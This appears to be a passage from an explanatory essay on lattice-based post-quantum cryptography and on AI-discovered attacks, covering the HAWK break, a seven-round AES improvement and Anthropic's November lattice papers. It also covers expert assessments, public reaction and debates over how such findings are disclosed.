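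Many lattice schemes use the Learning With Errors problem, in which an attacker has to recover secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 3 and y = 5, and arithmetic wraps around at 17, so 18 counts as 1. The owner publishes three equations.

```
2x + 7y ≈ 8
5x +  y ≈ 2
4x + 9y ≈ 6
```

The exact right-hand sides would be 7, 3 and 6. An attacker who treats the first two equations as exact gets x = 11 and y = 15, which is far from the secret.

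The owner can still read messages despite the errors. To send one bit, a sender adds the first and third equations to get 6x + 16y ≈ 14. The sender keeps the 14 to send a 0, or adds 8 (about half of 17) to send a 1, which gives 22, or 5 on the clock. The owner calculates 6 × 3 + 16 × 5, which is 13 on the clock. The owner reads 14 as a 0 because it is only one hour from 13, and 5 as a 1 because it is eight hours away.

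The lists of exact right-hand sides form a lattice, and the published list (8, 2, 6) is close to the lattice point (7, 3, 6). To find the secret, an attacker has to find that nearby point. With two unknowns, the attacker can try all 289 pairs, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns.

ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, are US standards published in 2024. To save space, they generate many rows of coefficients from a single row by shifting it and changing the sign of the number that wraps around. The row (1, 2, 3) gives (−3, 1, 2) and then (−2, −3, 1). A block of 256 × 256 coefficients needs 256 numbers this way instead of 65,536. The puzzle is called Ring-LWE when it uses one such block and Module-LWE when it uses several, as the two standards do. Even with this saving, setting up a key takes 2,272 bytes with the middle version of ML-KEM, compared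 with 64 for an elliptic-curve method (Patton and Schwabe, *Prepping for post-quantum*, 2025).

The extra structure might also help an attacker. Nobody has proved these problems hard, and *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) notes that confidence in them rests on decades of failed attacks. Proofs show that breaking random examples would also solve the worst cases of certain lattice problems. But *Beyond LWE* (2026) points out that for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, those worst cases are themselves about structured lattices. In September, *Adelic reduction of module lattices* (Bambury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still described structured lattices as "extremely resistant" to attempts to exploit their structure.

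### HAWK and a shortened AES

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The more serious one was against HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a future US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Earlier researchers had proved that HAWK could be attacked if a certain kind of symmetry in its lattice could be found efficiently, but they had not found one. Mythos found one in about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided it was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

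An attack on a small version of HAWK reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anyone can check the attack by running its code on that version, which HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. Larger keys remained impractical to recover, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original level of security, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

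In *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found it especially concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which suggests that other schemes may have similar weaknesses.

The other attack concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin it has. Mythos sped up the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, mainly by removing the need to guess one of 256 values. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 1.3 quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

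Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green thinks a Lean proof could help with results like this, which nobody can test by running them, but experts would still have to check that the theorem describes the right attack.

Mythos had access to published research and could run programs, so these results don't show what a confined prover could find. But the symmetry in HAWK's lattice is a purely mathematical fact. Keeping information about people out of a prover's training, as Hobson proposed, would not by itself stop the prover from finding such a fact.

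### The papers of 30 November

Anthropic's next results concerned the mathematics behind standards already in use. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems that is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning faster on large enough problems. It applies to versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Anthropic said that the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks at real key sizes, and that the company had tried and failed to turn it into a practical threat.

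Anthropic called this a limited signal that someone might later find weaknesses in structured lattices, and said its long-term confidence in them had fallen. According to the cryptocurrency news site The Block, the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the space-saving pattern. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* adds that attacks with conventional computers did not improve.

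Root.cz reports that Anthropic also published a Lean formalisation of the main claims. This matters because earlier claimed attacks on lattices have turned out to be wrong, including a 2024 quantum attack in which reviewers found a fatal flaw (Schneier on Security, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, 2024). Lean can catch a false step in such an argument, but someone still has to work out what the theorem means for a real system. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes this point about the November results, arguing that a verified proof does not necessarily establish the security consequences people attribute to it.

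### What "asymptotically faster" means

An algorithm can be faster in theory and useless in practice. Suppose, for example, that an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²).

| Key size n | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁹⁶ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³¹³⁶ |
| 65,536 | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

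The new attack is faster than the one it was supposed to improve on only at key sizes of roughly 12,000 and above, where it already needs about 2³⁰⁰⁰ steps. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could ever run the attack at those sizes. At the realistic size of 512, it is much worse than the earlier attack.

Longer keys still add much less security against the new attack than against the old one. In the example, increasing n from 16,384 to 65,536 raises the old attack's exponent by 12,288 but the new attack's by only 960. The 16 in the formula is also an obvious target for improvement. If someone reduced it to 1, the new attack would take 2⁸¹ steps at a key size of 512, far fewer than the old attack's 2¹²⁸.

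Anthropic's algorithm has the same general character. Root.cz describes its running time as quasi-polynomial under one way of scaling up the problem, which is the kind of growth in the example's last column. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That number has 302 digits. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the same figure as a number of quantum bits, but other reports of the assessment count operations.)

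### The review group's assessment

The figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who published an initial assessment on the same day as the papers. They called the scale of the attack "galactic", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. They expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and said the key question was whether improvements could ever reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, agreed about the scale but told The Block that "history points to large constants melting."

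CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, which includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The older systems would fall to a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs, so delay would be the greater risk. The group's other recommendations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes in part, prepare for the possibility that one of the new schemes fails:

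- choose the highest security level that each application can support
- use hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics
- design systems so that engineers can replace one scheme quickly
- have the US standards agency, NIST, give priority to more varied schemes, even if they are less efficient

The advice on hybrids bears on an older dispute over whether to use ML-KEM by itself. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a June defence of doing so, on the grounds that no known attack exploiting ML-KEM's structure beat general methods "at these parameters". That is still strictly true after Anthropic's papers, but encrypted data may have to stay secret for decades, so people choosing encryption also have to consider how quickly attacks might improve.

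### Rumours and the handling of the announcement

Anthropic shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Rumours soon spread that AI companies had made a much larger discovery. The main rumour was that they had found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, which would break RSA. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) notes that no company confirmed this. There was no published evidence for it.

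CIRG, formed partly to communicate calmly about such discoveries, added to the speculation. On 29 November Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis then clarified that the group was independent and that he had not meant to hint at anything.

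Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders to reassure the public. The Tech Portal reports that some experts told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic. Knodel places much of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers, and argues that the incentives behind AI hype conflict with responsible disclosure. Anthropic could probably have prevented much of the alarm by saying early on that its result did not affect deployed systems. But a company with a practical attack might have to stay silent while others prepared, and if harmless findings always came with early reassurance, that silence would suggest the finding was dangerous.

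On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The investor Nic Carter speculated in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) that a laboratory might have found a faster way to factor, or that the agency was worried about the lattice result. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the government has not said which discoveries prompted its advice. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other offices said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography. The NSA also still recommends standards that include lattice schemes, which suggests it does not think they are close to failing.

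### Stronger defences or a new hazard

So far, the practical effects of AI cryptanalysis support the view that publishing mathematics is mostly safe. HAWK failed before anyone depended on it, which is what NIST's review process is for. The seven-round attack did not break the full AES, and the November release also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT and a member of CIRG, argues that people should encourage the strongest AI models to attack cryptography, because only surviving those attacks would make it more trustworthy. Green adds that the timing is good because the world is already replacing its public-key systems.

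This argument depends on defenders learning of an attack first and having time to respond. A software update can usually fix a flaw in a program, but a flaw in the underlying mathematics affects every correct implementation and may force engineers to replace the cryptographic scheme. Some devices cannot accept a new scheme, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. The exposure is also large. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said that post-quantum encryption already protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network.

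Restricting an AI to true mathematics therefore does not limit what its results can change. Shor's algorithm and the break of SIKE had already shown this for human mathematics, and the attack on HAWK shows that an AI can find a theorem that ends a serious proposal. No AI is publicly known to have broken the mathematics underlying a deployed system, so there is still no example of severe harm. The risk also depends partly on what people choose to rely on, since the same attack would have been much worse if banks had already been using HAWK for ten years.

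A proof checker cannot screen out dangerous results. It would accept a correct proof that someone can break ML-KEM with little computation as readily as a correct proof about even numbers.

### Which theorems carry risk

The clearest danger comes from a theorem that provides a method, such as a fast algorithm for a problem whose difficulty keeps a deployed cipher secure. The computing resources the method needs at sizes used in practice matter more than its novelty. For example, Regev's 2023 improvement on Shor's algorithm needs fewer operations for sufficiently large numbers, but it was not clearly better in practice.

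The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no comparable effect. An attacker did not need a proof to run a program whose speed depends on the hypothesis and see whether it finished in time. The proof makes the program's speed certain but does not supply a new program. Its techniques might eventually help someone design one. However, K33 Research, a cryptocurrency research firm, said that recent AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics, including the claimed Riemann proof, had not shown Bitcoin's cryptography to be compromised.

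The potential harm of theorems about structure is harder to judge in advance. The symmetry in HAWK's lattice became dangerous because others had already proved what an attacker could do with it. Kani's theorem, which concerns gluing curves, was harmless until someone designed a cipher that it could break. An owner who told a prover to avoid cryptography would have had no reason to block a question about gluing curves. Theorems can also make systems safer, for example by showing that breaking a cipher is at least as hard as solving some well-studied problem.

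### Who decides whether to publish

In practice, the company that finds a result decides how to disclose it. Anthropic shared its attack with HAWK's designers in June, published it in July, and shared drafts of both sets of results with the US government. It wrote in July that academia, government and industry needed to work out what researchers should do if an AI found an attack with immediate consequences. CIRG now advises on such disclosures, but at launch it did not say on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure told MeriTalk that the US government needs a formal process for evaluating and disclosing weaknesses found with AI.

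Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Chris Peikert, another member of CIRG, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Publishing failed attacks would help people decide which schemes to trust, and would make a company's silence about a particular cipher more noticeable.

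As a compromise, Google withheld the algorithm for its improved quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography but published a proof that the algorithm exists, according to The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026). sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security* (2026) explains that Google used a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that someone has a solution without revealing it, to avoid handing the algorithm to adversaries. Defenders could then prepare for the attack without seeing its details, but adversaries also learned that a better algorithm exists.

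Secrecy of this kind would have to last a long time to protect everyone. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange and until 2035 to move the rest. If a competitor can repeat a discovery for about $100,000, roughly what the HAWK attack cost, whoever found it first can't count on keeping it secret that long.
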